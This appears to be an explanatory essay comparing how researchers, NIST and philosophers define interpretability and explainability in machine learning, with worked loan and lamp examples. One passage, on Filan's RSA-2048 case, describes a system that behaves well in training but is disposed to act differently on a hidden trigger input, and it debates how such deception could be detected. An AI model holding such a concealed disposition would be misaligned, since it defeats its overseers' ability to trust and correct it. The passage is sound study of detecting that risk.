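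The nearest-neighbour method works like the clerk's table of past cases, but when there are only two inputs, the bank can plot its past customers as dots on a chart. The applicant can then see which dots lie closest to hers, and so where her result came from.

The exam is different because the working on the page isn't the process that produced the answer. A marker can follow each line and see why the answer is what it is. But the student may have worked backwards from a guess, and the page doesn't show how they would tackle another problem.

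Filan agreed that the seven examples divided roughly as the commenter proposed, depending on how large the tree was. He wouldn't say whether they all counted as "interpretable".

### The chess player and the minimax program

The commenter then imagined a game of chess between a person and a minimax robot. The person moves their queen to the opponent's side of the board. Asked whether they see a route to checkmate, they say no. They wanted to be more aggressive, and they plan to bring out a bishop next and try to force a win from there. The robot moves a rook forward. Asked why, it replies that it analyzed 918,912 moves and countermoves and found that this one had the minimum possible loss according to its scoring system. Which kind of transparency would help more in finding each player's mistakes?

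The player has given a reason for the move. A coach can respond to the plan, perhaps by pointing out that the queen will be trapped before the bishop arrives. But the coach can't tell from the plan what went on in the player's head, or what the player would do on another board.

The robot has answered the how-question accurately, but the same answer with a different number would be accurate for almost any other move in the game. It doesn't explain what was wrong with moving the knight instead. So for this single output, answering the how-question leaves the other question unanswered, which didn't happen with the large tree.

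Filan thought each answer was better for a different purpose. The person's answer is more likely to reveal specific high-level chess mistakes, and it lets a chess player give advice. The robot's answer is easier to analyze mathematically, carries over better to other boards and is less likely to be confabulated. It also reveals cognitive mistakes better and gives a programmer a clearer idea of how to improve the algorithm, which in this case mostly means making it look further ahead.

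The robot in the example could be more helpful. To choose the rook move, a minimax program has to evaluate the alternatives, so a designer could have it give a faithful reason, such as that moving the knight would have lost a bishop in two moves. The mechanism contains the information needed to answer the why-question, but someone still has to select the part that matters to the person asking.

Filan's further reason for preferring mechanisms was timing. He wanted concepts such as agency to have "structural" definitions, based on facts about a system that are easily accessible before it runs. He rejected "performance-based" definitions, based on facts that can be known only while it is running, because by then the system could already be dangerous. This distinction is close to the one between static and dynamic properties. A justification for an output is available only once the system has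 produced that output, which may be too late for Filan's purposes.

His example involves RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody could factor when he was writing. A system might behave well throughout training but be disposed to act differently if its input ever contained the factors. Because that input would never appear in training, developers could collect an honest explanation for every output there and still miss the disposition, so they would have to find it by examining the system's mechanism.

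The commenter was also worried about deceptive AI, but came to the opposite conclusion. If an unusual input makes a system deceive people, a tool that explains behaviour on particular inputs could catch the deception when it happens. A mathematical description of the whole system would probably be so long that developers would struggle to see how it implied deception. Another commenter compared the task with understanding a laptop. Engineers design laptops for other people to understand, yet this commenter didn't understand one mechanistically, even with a lot of training in computer science. Filan replied that only a system's developers would need to understand it, and he considered it an open question whether they could.

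### Trust without access to the mechanism

People rely on each other's explanations even though nobody can read another person's brain. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton mentions someone who is refused a loan and wants to know the reasoning so that they can strengthen their next application or contest a false premise. A wiring diagram of the loan officer's brain wouldn't help them do either. Reasons for particular acts also matter in law, where the same death can be murder or manslaughter depending on intention.

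In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, Elton (2020) argues that the human brain appears to be an overfit "black box", and that if evolution produced an uninterpretable model, advanced AI will probably be uninterpretable too. Yet people trust each other, partly because they can explain their decisions in terms that make sense to others. Elton therefore proposes designing AI systems that give both a decision and an explanation, each with a level of confidence. They would also warn users when a case fell outside the range where they work well.

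This is the best practical argument for developing explainability separately, because it doesn't depend on anyone learning to read large networks. But Elton treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, and his condition for trust still involves the mechanism. People don't need access to it, but they have to believe that the speaker isn't being deliberately deceptive and that the explanation maps onto the process in the speaker's brain. Experiments on introspection can test how often people's explanations of themselves meet this condition.

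Elton's own work shows how an explanation could misrepresent a model's method. Radiologists find the L1 vertebra on a scan by working down from the top of the body to the last vertebra with ribs, and L1 is the next one. Elton and his collaborators trained networks to find L1, but the networks were brittle, and he suspects they used another method, such as looking for a bright object just above the kidneys. An added module that explained each result by counting ribs would convince a radiologist, but if Elton is right, the explanation would be wrong.

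Elton finds the same gap in two published networks that classify lung nodules. Each network diagnoses the nodule and scores visual attributes such as its texture and how spherical it is. Their designers claim that the attributes explain the diagnosis because the diagnosis and attribute branches share their early layers. Elton objects that they present no evidence that the diagnosis is related to the attribute scores.

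He suggests measuring the connection at the layer where the branches split. For an attribute A and a diagnosis D, the score is

R(A) = Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D) × MI(Lᵢ, A)

where Lᵢ is the activity of the i-th unit in that layer and MI is mutual information. The score is high when the units that carry information about the diagnosis also carry information about the attribute. Unfortunately that can happen without the network using the attribute. If spiky nodules in the data also tend to be large, a unit that responds to size will carry information about spikiness too, and the score will be high even if the diagnosis depends on size alone. Elton cautions in a footnote that the measure doesn't track the flow of information through the network.

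His other test is to train a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If this model is less accurate than the network, the network must be using something the explanation leaves out. If it is equally accurate, the network still may not be using the attributes, just as the bank's surrogate tree could match its network without describing it.

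## Two views that give the words other meanings

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler disagree with Atakishiyev and colleagues about what explainability is, but both groups use "interpretability" for the how-question, while NIST uses "explainability". In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that neural networks of any size are already explainable, and that interpretation is something people do to an explanation afterwards.

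### NIST's definitions

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary guide released in January 2023 for organizations that build or use AI, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". It defines interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". According to the guide, people can use transparency to learn what happened in the system, explainability to learn how the system made a decision, and interpretability to learn why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

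The guide suggests that developers describe how a system functions when it lacks explainability, in terms that suit the reader's role, knowledge and skill. If the system lacks interpretability, they can often tell people why it made a particular prediction or recommendation. For the refused loan applicant, that would be a sentence about her missed payment, but Atakishiyev and colleagues would call that sentence an explanation.

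NIST's "why" combines two requests. The applicant may want the reasons for her refusal, which is one of the two senses of "why" used so far. She may also want to know what the refusal means for her, such as whether to apply again next year or give up on this bank. This is a third sense, and she could get either answer without the other.

NIST says on its web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* that it is revising version 1.0. Its April 2026 concept note on AI in critical infrastructure still uses the framework's definitions of trustworthiness characteristics, and its online resource centre still carried version 1.0 in August 2026. The 2023 definitions were therefore still current that summer, though the revision could change them.

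### Verbatim and gist

For the psychology behind its usage, the framework refers readers to a report David Broniatowski wrote for the agency, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The report draws mainly on fuzzy-trace theory, a theory of memory and decision making. According to the theory, people form several mental representations of a piece of information at the same time. These include a verbatim representation, which keeps the exact detail, and a gist representation, which keeps the bottom-line meaning that people work out using what they already know.

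Gists vary in precision. The simplest are categories, such as "some" and "none". If two options fall into the same category, people can compare them by "more" and "less", and if that doesn't help, they can use the exact figures. They prefer to base decisions on the least precise representation that still makes a meaningful distinction. Someone planning a day at the beach may see an hourly chart of the probability of rain, conclude that there is "essentially no chance of rain", and go.

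A gist can contain more insight than the numbers it comes from. Broniatowski imagines several models that classify accounts as malicious or not, with both classes equally common. One model is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%, so a novice would prefer the first. An expert sees that the first is hardly better than a coin toss, while the second would be right 73.3% of the time if you reversed its answers. A third model has perfect precision, meaning every account it flagged was malicious. An experienced modeller would find that score "too good to be true" and suspect a fault in the implementation.

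Broniatowski uses this theory to distinguish interpretation from explanation. He defines an interpretation as a gist that puts an output in context so that someone can make a decision. He defines an explanation as a detailed description of the process that produced the output, regardless of what the output means to anyone. An explanation is therefore closer to a verbatim representation, though he doesn't equate them. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

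The bank's formula gave our applicant a score of 1.8, and she needed 2. A verbatim representation of that output is the number 1.8. The explanation is the arithmetic that combines her income, her missed payment and her years in work. The simplest gist is "refused", and a more useful one is that the bank considers her slightly too risky because she missed a payment. A banker who knows the formula might have a different gist, "borderline", because one more year in work would have been enough.

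Broniatowski gives the example of a rejected rental application. The explanation is that a statistical model with certain coefficients gave the applicant a probability of success below the threshold. The interpretation is that she has no rental history, which landlords regard as a risk. She can understand the interpretation without knowing any machine learning, as long as she knows why landlords care about rental history, and she can learn from it that she should build one up.

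So interpretation in this sense relies on domain knowledge, as explainability does for Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler. But they ask whether the model itself can be mapped onto that knowledge, while Broniatowski asks whether a user can apply the knowledge to the output.

He also wants interpretations to refer to the user's values. Suppose a medical model puts the chance that a patient's throat infection is bacterial at 5–10% and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation would only list the symptoms and their coefficients and show how they add up to that probability. From an interpretation, the physician would learn that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. A physician may still prescribe them to a patient who is especially susceptible to bacterial infection. It's much easier to see when such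 an exception makes sense from the interpretation than from a list of coefficients.

### How and why as directions on a ladder

The report also has a diagram of a loan system with five levels, adapted from the work of Jens Rasmussen, who studied how engineers think about complex systems such as nuclear power plants. The top level is the system's purpose, which is to recommend loans. The levels below it are the credit score, the neural network that determines the score, the computation, and the physical machines. You answer "how?" by moving down a level and "why?" by moving up. For example, the bank recommends loans by determining credit scores, and it runs the network to determine them.

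So "how" and "why" depend on where you start. The credit score answers a how-question about the loan recommendation and a why-question about the network.

The answer to this kind of "why" is a purpose, which won't help our applicant. If she asks why her score was so low and the bank answers from one level up, she learns that it uses scores to recommend loans. Somebody has to look down the ladder, at how the system calculated the score, to find out that her missed payment was the reason. NIST puts reasons for an output under "why", but on Broniatowski's ladder they come from the levels that explain "how".

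The evidence for fuzzy-trace theory mostly concerns how people handle numbers and texts. Broniatowski reviews studies in which experts relied on gist more than novices did, and others in which people recognized both the exact detail and the gist but preferred to decide by the gist. These findings support his claim that a person can know what an output means without knowing how a system produced it, and the reverse. He extends them to machine learning largely by analogy, with some preliminary data. Experiments can't settle which of the two representations should be called "interpretability", because that is a choice of vocabulary.

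In NIST's vocabulary, how interpretable or explainable the bank's network is also depends on the user. People differ in their mathematical ability, their training and how much they like mental effort, so Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of either property applies to everyone. For example, a developer may find the list of coefficients helpful while the applicant finds it useless.

### The same chart with its labels exchanged

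A chart of the bank's systems could have the how-question on its horizontal axis, with the lending formula and the small tree at the easy end and the deep network at the hard end. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler would label this axis "interpretability" and the vertical axis, for the why-question, "explainability". NIST would swap the two labels. The systems would stay where they are, since changing the label doesn't make the network's weights any easier to follow.

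Swapping the meanings could cause misunderstandings. Suppose the bank tells a regulator that its network is "interpretable but not explainable". If the regulator follows NIST, they would take this to mean that customers can tell what the network's decisions mean but nobody can describe how it reaches them, which could well be true. A physicist who follows Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler would take it to mean that people understand the network's workings but can't connect them with what bankers know about lending, which is almost certainly false.

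Systems keep their places on the vertical axis only if the physicists and NIST mean the same thing by "why". If the 0.8 in the lending formula is a clerical error, the formula has a poor link to knowledge about lending and belongs near the bottom of the physicists' axis. But customers might still know exactly what a refusal means and what they could do about it, which would put the formula near the top of NIST's. Converting one chart into the other therefore requires checking the placements on the vertical axis as well as swapping the labels.

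### Four ways to explain a neural network

Erasmus and colleagues think that researchers in explainable AI have repeated work on explanation that philosophers of science have been doing since the 1940s. Their paper applies four philosophical theories of explanation to neural networks. In each, an explanation has something to be explained, something that explains it, and a process that connects them.

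Their example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to assess the density of breast tissue, because dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. The network has 18 layers and learned from 41,479 mammograms. It classifies each image as fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense. It agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time in testing and 90% of the time after the hospital started using it in the clinic.

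In the *deductive-nomological* account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948, you explain an event by deducing it from premises that include at least one law. For example, a steel ball on a table moves because magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet close. To explain why the network called a mammogram "dense", you list every weight, the connections between the units, the numbers in the image, and the rule that the network assigns an image to its most probable class. The classification then follows by arithmetic.

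Erasmus and colleagues require only a law-like premise, so these weights can qualify even though a law is supposed to be general and they belong to a single network. They determine that network's output for any image it could be given.

Hempel's *inductive-statistical* account covers events that are only probable. A mutated BRCA1 gene makes breast cancer more likely, so it can help explain why a particular patient has the disease. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain the network's accuracy by citing its training method and training images. This is a good answer for a hospital that wants to know why the network usually agrees with its radiologists, but it doesn't explain why the network classified a particular patient's scan as it did.

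In Wesley Salmon's *causal-mechanical* account, you explain an event by showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. For example, noise cancellation works because one sound wave meets another with the opposite phase. For the mammogram, the causal processes include feeding in the image and the operations of each layer, and they interact through the signals passed between units.

On the *new mechanist* account, an explanation describes, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly bring something about, as a textbook diagram does for how cells make proteins. In the network, the entities are units and layers, and their activities include sending and receiving signals. The mechanism starts with an image and ends with a category. You could also describe the electronic circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues see no need to unless something about the classification turns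 out to depend on them. They add that an artificial network is in some ways easier to explain than the brain because it involves no chemistry that needs describing.

### Why size makes no difference

None of these accounts limits how long or difficult an explanation can be. If you replace one law with a hundred laws that jointly imply it, you still have a deduction, and a mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues use the term "indefeasibility of explanation" for the idea that complexity can make an explanation worse but can't stop it from being one. The bank's 50,000 weights, together with the applicant's three facts and the cut-off, explain why she was refused, just as the short formula does.

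False premises, however, can stop something from being an explanation. The paper illustrates this with an old philosophical example about hexed salt. Mentioning the hex when you explain why the salt dissolved makes the explanation worse, because the hex is irrelevant. But if you claim that *only* hexed salt dissolves, you haven't explained anything, because the claim is false. This standard also excludes an explanation module that gives fluent but false reasons.

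Erasmus and colleagues argue that added complexity makes a system harder to understand but doesn't remove the explanation. They therefore reject the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. People often assume that accurate systems have to be complex, that complex systems are less explainable, and that nobody can assess whether an unexplainable system is trustworthy. These assumptions imply that making a medical system more accurate makes it harder to trust, which Erasmus and colleagues find unintuitive.

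### Interpretation as a more understandable explanation

For Erasmus and colleagues, an interpretation starts with an explanation that someone finds hard to understand and produces another that they find easier. Interpretability is the ability to provide an interpretation. An explanation that is already easy to understand is trivially interpretable. The bank's small tree is an example, because reading the applicant's path through it is enough to understand it.

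The paper classifies interpretations in several ways. A *partial* interpretation gives a new explanation of the same thing, such as a shorter derivation of the same result. A *total* interpretation changes every part, including the thing explained. Suppose that in an account of the mammogram network, a variable *v* is relevant to its classifications, and someone discovers that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on the scan. In the new account, white tissue is relevant, and *v* no longer appears.

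An interpretation can also be *local*, which here means that it covers only some of what the original explanation covered. If the original accounts for a set of outputs D and the new one for a set D′, the new one is local relative to the original when D′ is a subset of D. Take a network that has learned the absolute-value function,

h(x) = |x|

If you care only about positive inputs, you can replace this with f(x) = x, which is simpler and exactly right for those inputs. Whether an explanation is local or global therefore depends on what you compare it with. An explanation of all refusals is local relative to an explanation of all the bank's decisions, and an explanation of one applicant's refusal is even more local.

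Interpretation by *approximation* replaces the network's function f with a simpler function g that gives similar outputs. One measure of the difference is

∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx

which is small when the two functions nearly agree. The surrogate tree from the first section is an approximation of this kind. Popular tools such as LIME and SHAP combine approximation with locality. They fit a simple model that imitates the network only for inputs close to the case in question. For a mammogram, this kind of method can show roughly which pixels led the network to call the tissue dense, and a person may be able to make sense of the result by looking at it.

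Interpretation by *isomorphism* restates an explanation in another form with the same structure, in the hope that the reader is more familiar with that form. The paper compares this with translation, which can help because someone who understands a sentence in English doesn't automatically understand the equivalent sentence in another language.

Decision trees show the limits of both methods. A tree can imitate a network as closely as you like if it grows large enough, but trees that accurately imitate useful networks tend to be very large. Pruning the tree until people can read it makes it less accurate. If you keep it accurate, you lose the gain from simplification, and the only remaining advantage is that some people are more comfortable with trees.

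### The quadrant that the physicists leave empty

A large network is explainable in Erasmus and colleagues' sense because its weights and input are enough to derive any output. It is hard to interpret as a whole, although people may be able to interpret single outputs. On Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler's plane, the quadrant for models that are explainable but not interpretable is generally empty, but Erasmus and colleagues would put most large networks in or near it.

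Erasmus and colleagues also reverse the order of the two steps. They need an explanation before they have anything to interpret, whereas Lucie-Smith and colleagues had to interpret their network's extra number before they could explain it. Broniatowski thinks people form interpretations and explanations in parallel, so an interpretation doesn't have to come from an explanation.

You can derive the applicant's refusal from the 50,000 weights without knowing anything about why people repay loans. That derivation would satisfy Erasmus and colleagues, but not Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, who require a link to domain knowledge.

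However, explainability in the philosophers' sense is a poor way to classify models, because the formula, the small tree and the deep network are all explainable. Only interpretability separates them, and it depends on who needs to understand the explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues also have a broader idea of explanation than NIST, although both connect explainability with a system's mechanism. In the NIST report, Broniatowski calls deep networks prototypical black boxes and associates them with low explainability because their workings are inaccessible to human users. Erasmus and colleagues would count a complete account of those workings as an explanation even if no user could follow it.

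### An explanation that nobody can grasp

Many people will feel that a list of 50,000 weights isn't an explanation, and some philosophers agree. Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein developed *pragmatic* theories of explanation, in which whether something explains depends partly on the context and the audience. By that standard, you haven't explained the refusal to the applicant if she can't understand what you gave her.

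Erasmus and colleagues accept that different situations call for different kinds of explanation, but reply that you can choose among the traditional accounts to suit your purpose without making the audience part of the definition. They also note that pragmatic theories keep the basic structure of the traditional accounts and add conditions, so a pragmatist could adapt Erasmus and colleagues' theory of interpretation.

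Erasmus and colleagues mainly reply that explanation and understanding are different things. Recent philosophers of understanding mostly agree that to understand something you need an explanation of it and something more. For Henk de Regt this is a theory that the scientist finds intelligible, while for Michael Strevens it is a psychological state of "grasping" the explanation. The same explanation might therefore be enough for the engineer who built a network to understand it, but not for a radiologist. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that you can explain things you don't understand, and that doing so is a normal part of learning.

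This reply has two weaknesses. Even if understanding requires an explanation, it doesn't follow that an explanation can exist without understanding. A pragmatist can also accept that understanding varies from person to person and say that explanation varies with it, so that the list of weights explains the decision to the engineer but not to the radiologist. The paper does give a reason to keep the two ideas apart, since doing so allows it to locate the problem with large networks in people's understanding. But someone who thinks an explanation has to help its audience can reasonably refuse to separate them.

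This disagreement has limited practical effect. Erasmus and colleagues admit that their definition includes many bad and unsatisfying explanations, and they don't think a patient should have to settle for one. They would say she needs an interpretation, while a pragmatist would say she needs an explanation. Either way, someone has to decide what would make the account understandable to her before anyone can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded. Erasmus and colleagues concede that their theory doesn't settle this.

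The table compares the four classifications. Neither NIST nor Erasmus and colleagues discuss the bank's small tree, so their entries for it come from applying their definitions.

| Classification | Interpretability | Explainability | Small decision tree | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler | How well a person can understand or approximate the model's workings | How well a person can map the model onto domain knowledge | Interpretable; explainable only if its splits follow established knowledge | Barely interpretable; not explainable unless someone can interpret it and link it to that knowledge |
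| Atakishiyev and colleagues | How well a person can read and analyze the trained model | Whether the system gives reasons for its outputs | High on both | Low on both; an added explanation module makes the system explainable |
| NIST | What the output means to the user, given the system's purpose | How well someone can describe the mechanism behind the output | Explainable; interpretable if the user can tell what the output means | Hard to explain; interpretable if the user can tell what the output means |
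| Erasmus and colleagues | Whether someone can turn an explanation into a more understandable one | Whether an accurate explanation exists, however complex | Explainable; trivially interpretable | Explainable; hard to interpret as a whole, easier for single outputs |

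## Whether a system can be explainable without being interpretable

Gambhir and colleagues leave the quadrant for explainable but uninterpretable systems empty because they think explaining a model takes two steps. You first interpret the model by picking out one of its components or a regularity in its behaviour, and only then can you connect what you found with domain knowledge.

Suppose a banker suspects that the bank's neural network penalizes applicants with short work histories, and she knows why such people default more often. Her knowledge doesn't explain the network's behavior until someone shows that the network does penalize them. One way to check is to look for the units responsible. Another is to run old applications through the network with only the years of work changed.

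Part of this conclusion follows from how Gambhir and colleagues define explainability, so anyone who defines it differently can reject the conclusion. They also make a weaker claim in one passage, that interpretability is "sometimes necessary" for explainability.

### Ten loops and a fast copy

Gambhir and colleagues test the argument on two hard cases. The first is a prediction from the theory of the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate such predictions as a series of corrections, which get harder to compute as they include more "loops". At ten loops, the integrals are close to impossible to compute. But a physicist can still tell how parts of the answer depend on α_s, the strength of the force. For example, if a term is proportional to α_s¹⁰, raising α_s by 1% raises the term by about 10%, whatever the values of the integrals. Gambhir and colleagues count this as a partial interpretation,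 and they think the prediction is explainable because of it.

The second case is a surrogate for a slow simulation: a flow-based model, which is a network that turns random noise into outputs like the simulation's. Its workings are opaque, but physicists can vary the noise and check how the surrogate behaves in various limits. Gambhir and colleagues call the surrogate explainable if people understand, in terms of the physics it imitates, where it works and where it fails. Much of that understanding comes from the original simulation.

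The surrogate is the harder case for the dependence argument. Physicists learn something from the structure of the ten-loop calculation, but from the surrogate they learn only how the outputs behave. If that counts as interpretation, you can partly interpret any system you can run, even one you can't see inside. The dependence argument is then true, but it means little more than that you can't explain a model you know nothing about. If learning how the outputs behave doesn't count, the surrogate is explainable without being interpretable.

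Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability to include being able to "approximately characterize" how outputs relate to inputs, so a rough account of that relationship counts as interpretation. They call AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, extremely difficult to interpret. Yet they explain its predictions by its designers' built-in assumption that parts of a protein that sit close together have correlated histories of mutation. In their view, people had to interpret AlphaFold's structure to know this.

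### An empty quadrant or a raised floor

All three examples combine a little interpretability with a lot of explainability, which is what you'd expect to find in the supposedly empty quadrant. To see why, put both properties on a scale from 0 to 1, with I for interpretability and E for explainability. The dependence argument supports this claim:

if E > 0, then I > 0

An empty quadrant, with the dividing lines at the midpoints, would require a stronger one:

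if E > ½, then I > ½

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A ten-loop prediction with an interpretability of 0.1 and an explainability of 0.9 would fit the first claim but contradict the second. These numbers are invented, since nobody has a unit for either property, but the objection doesn't depend on them.

To complete their argument, Gambhir and colleagues would have to show that a model can't be much more explainable than it is interpretable. They don't argue for that, and some of their own remarks count against it. They say that lattice gauge theory, which simulates forces on a grid of points, must be highly explainable even though it is numerically very complex. Their argument shows that an explainable model must be at least slightly interpretable, but not that the quadrant for explainable, uninterpretable models is empty, unless that quadrant is limited to models that nobody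 can interpret at all.

How much interpretation you need also depends on what you want to explain. The banker needs one fact about the network's behaviour to explain why it penalizes short careers, but would need many more to explain its decisions in general.

### LIME and Shapley values

The most popular tools for explaining single outputs require almost no knowledge of how a model works. Using LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) only requires running the model. To explain our applicant's refusal, the bank would make many slightly altered copies of her file and record the network's score for each. It would then fit a simple formula, usually a linear one, to those scores, giving more weight to the copies most like her real file. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. The bank has to choose how to alter the files and how quickly the weights fall as the copies become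 less like the original, and Gambhir and colleagues warn that these choices can change the explanation significantly.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ(f) = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f_{S∪{i}}(x) − f_S(x) ]

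where F is the set of all features and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The term f_S(x) is the model's output when it has only the features in S, with the others averaged out. The second bracket is therefore the change in the output when i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Put together, φᵢ is the average change that feature i makes, over every order in which you could add the features. SHAP is a widely used program for computing these values.

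### One attribution for two mechanisms

Suppose a machine has two switches and a lamp. In one version, the lamp lights only if both switches are on (an AND rule). In the other, it lights if at least one is on (an OR rule).

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 | 1 |
| off | on | 0 | 1 |
| on | on | 1 | 1 |

Both switches are on, and the lamp is lit. The baseline is both off, so a switch that isn't in S counts as off. There are two possible orders, each with a weight of ½, and the Shapley value of switch 1 is

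AND: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5

OR: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

Switch 2 also gets 0.5 under both rules. But if you turn one switch off, the AND lamp goes out and the OR lamp stays lit. So the same attribution fits two mechanisms that respond differently to the same change.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies, and this result follows from two of them. By the *efficiency* axiom, the attributions must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, which is 1 here. By the *symmetry* axiom, interchangeable features must get equal shares. Any rule that treats the switches alike and goes from 0 with both off to 1 with both on therefore gives each switch 0.5.

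Whether a user can tell AND from OR by reading only LIME's coefficients depends on the weights given to the four rows of the table. If you fit a linear formula with equal weights, each switch gets a coefficient of 0.5 under both rules, and only the constant term differs. If you give the row with both switches on a weight of 1, the rows with one switch on ½ each, and the row with both off ¼, each coefficient is about 0.67 for AND and 0.33 for OR.

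*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) states that, in general, individual Shapley values can't show whether features work together or duplicate each other. That requires a measure of their interaction, such as the one in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), which subtracts the value of each feature alone from the value of the two together. For the lamp, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 under AND and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 under OR. The measure distinguishes the rules because it keeps the information in the table's rows with only one switch on, which the average discards.

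Real models have OR-like interactions too. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) gives the example of a model that judges the sentiment of "This movie is boring and disappointing". Either adjective alone produces the negative effect, so you have to mask both to remove it.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who has a low income and a missed payment, and a Shapley calculation assigns half of the refusal to each. If the bank refuses only people with both problems, she can get the loan by fixing either one, but if it refuses people with either problem, she has to fix both. The attribution correctly explains the refusal in one sense, by giving each fact's average contribution, and she can have it without knowing the rule. To learn what she should do next, she needs to know more about how the bank decides.

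### Wrong somewhere

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticises explanations of opaque models more generally. She defines an "explanation" as a second model that replicates most of the first one's behaviour. If the second model were completely faithful, it would equal the first, and people could use it instead of the black box. So an explanation that is worth having alongside a black box must be wrong in some cases. Rudin adds that if it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. A user who can't tell which cases fall in that 10% can't fully trust any of the explanations, or the black box itself.

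A second model, like the bank's surrogate tree, can match the original model's predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would call such second models "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations". For high-stakes decisions, she wants interpretable models from the start, and says that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

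Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong works for a simplified copy of a whole model but is weaker against explanations that cover less. For example, the simpler function that Erasmus and colleagues substitute for |x| is exactly right for positive inputs. The Shapley values of the two switches aren't false either, but they leave out something the user may need. Rudin makes this complaint separately. She shows saliency maps for one photo in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looks essentially the same. The maps show which pixels affect the network's output but not how the network uses them.

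*No silver bullet* proposes explaining single predictions by computing answers to why-questions that are correct and irreducible, meaning that dropping any feature would make them incorrect. It argues that people need such answers even for interpretable models, because the reasons they read off a model can include many redundant features. In the bank's small tree, for example, an applicant with a missed payment and an income of 20,000 follows a path that includes both facts. But her income is below both of the tree's thresholds (50,000 after a missed payment and 30,000 otherwise), so the missed payment is redundant. Rudin says that interpretable models provide their own explanations, but the explanation this tree provides is true and still misleading about what the applicant should fix.

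An explanation built into a model isn't necessarily faithful. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of networks with attention, a step that takes a weighted sum of internal representations. People can read the weights and often take them to show which words mattered, but a large weight in one position may not refer to the word in that position, because in the classic design another network mixes the words together before the weights apply.

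Rudin's best point is that post-hoc methods aren't guaranteed to succeed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that they can succeed in principle, but that ordinary training optimizes only for prediction and so doesn't ensure it. Even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary, because many different models may fit the same data about equally well. If the bank retrained its network and the new one was just as accurate but worked differently, the applicant might get a different explanation, and both explanations could be faithful. This arbitrariness isn't limited to black boxes, since two equally accurate decision trees can differ in the same way.

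### Tested approximations and checkable models

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximate but argues that scientists can still learn from them. Scientists use simplified models all the time and know roughly where the simplifications fail. Oh applies the same standard to explanations and calls it "bounded factivity". An explanation should be true within limits that its users state openly, and they should also test it. For example, if an attribution method suggests that a diagnostic model relies on some biological feature, researchers can treat this as a hypothesis about the disease and check it against other evidence.

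Oh answers Rudin with an analogy to maps and territories. An interpretable model simplifies the world and a post-hoc explanation simplifies a model, so Oh argues that anyone who accepts the first kind of imperfection should be able to accept the second. But someone who uses a post-hoc explanation to learn about the world accepts both kinds at once. Suppose a network makes correct yes-or-no predictions for 90% of borrowers, and a surrogate agrees with the network on 90% of them. The surrogate could then be right about anywhere from 80% to 100% of borrowers, depending on how many of its disagreements with the network are cases the network got wrong.

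Oh also limits the defence to accessible models used in science and excludes methods that perform no better than random attribution. An empirical test can show that a hypothesis about disease is true, however the model reached its diagnosis. Missed payments may well predict default, but our applicant wants to know whether this network refused her because of one, and evidence about borrowers in general can't show that.

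Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, agrees with Rudin that explanations are "necessarily wrong" but rejects the choice between explaining black boxes and building interpretable models. He defines interpretability as how well a person can understand a predictor by considering only the predictor. Explainability covers methods that present information the person cannot see that way. He thinks interpretability and explainability should be used together.

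Users have to take an explanation of a black box on trust, because they can compare it only with other explanations. Leblanc points to TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for trees, which can assign a nonzero value to a feature that has no influence on the prediction. He also reproduces a test in which researchers trained one network on handwritten digits with the correct labels and another on the same digits with random labels. The two networks' saliency maps looked similar, although the second had learned nothing about digits. Users of an interpretable model can check a suspicious explanation against the model itself. The explanation is also likely to be "less wrong", since a simpler model needs less simplifying.

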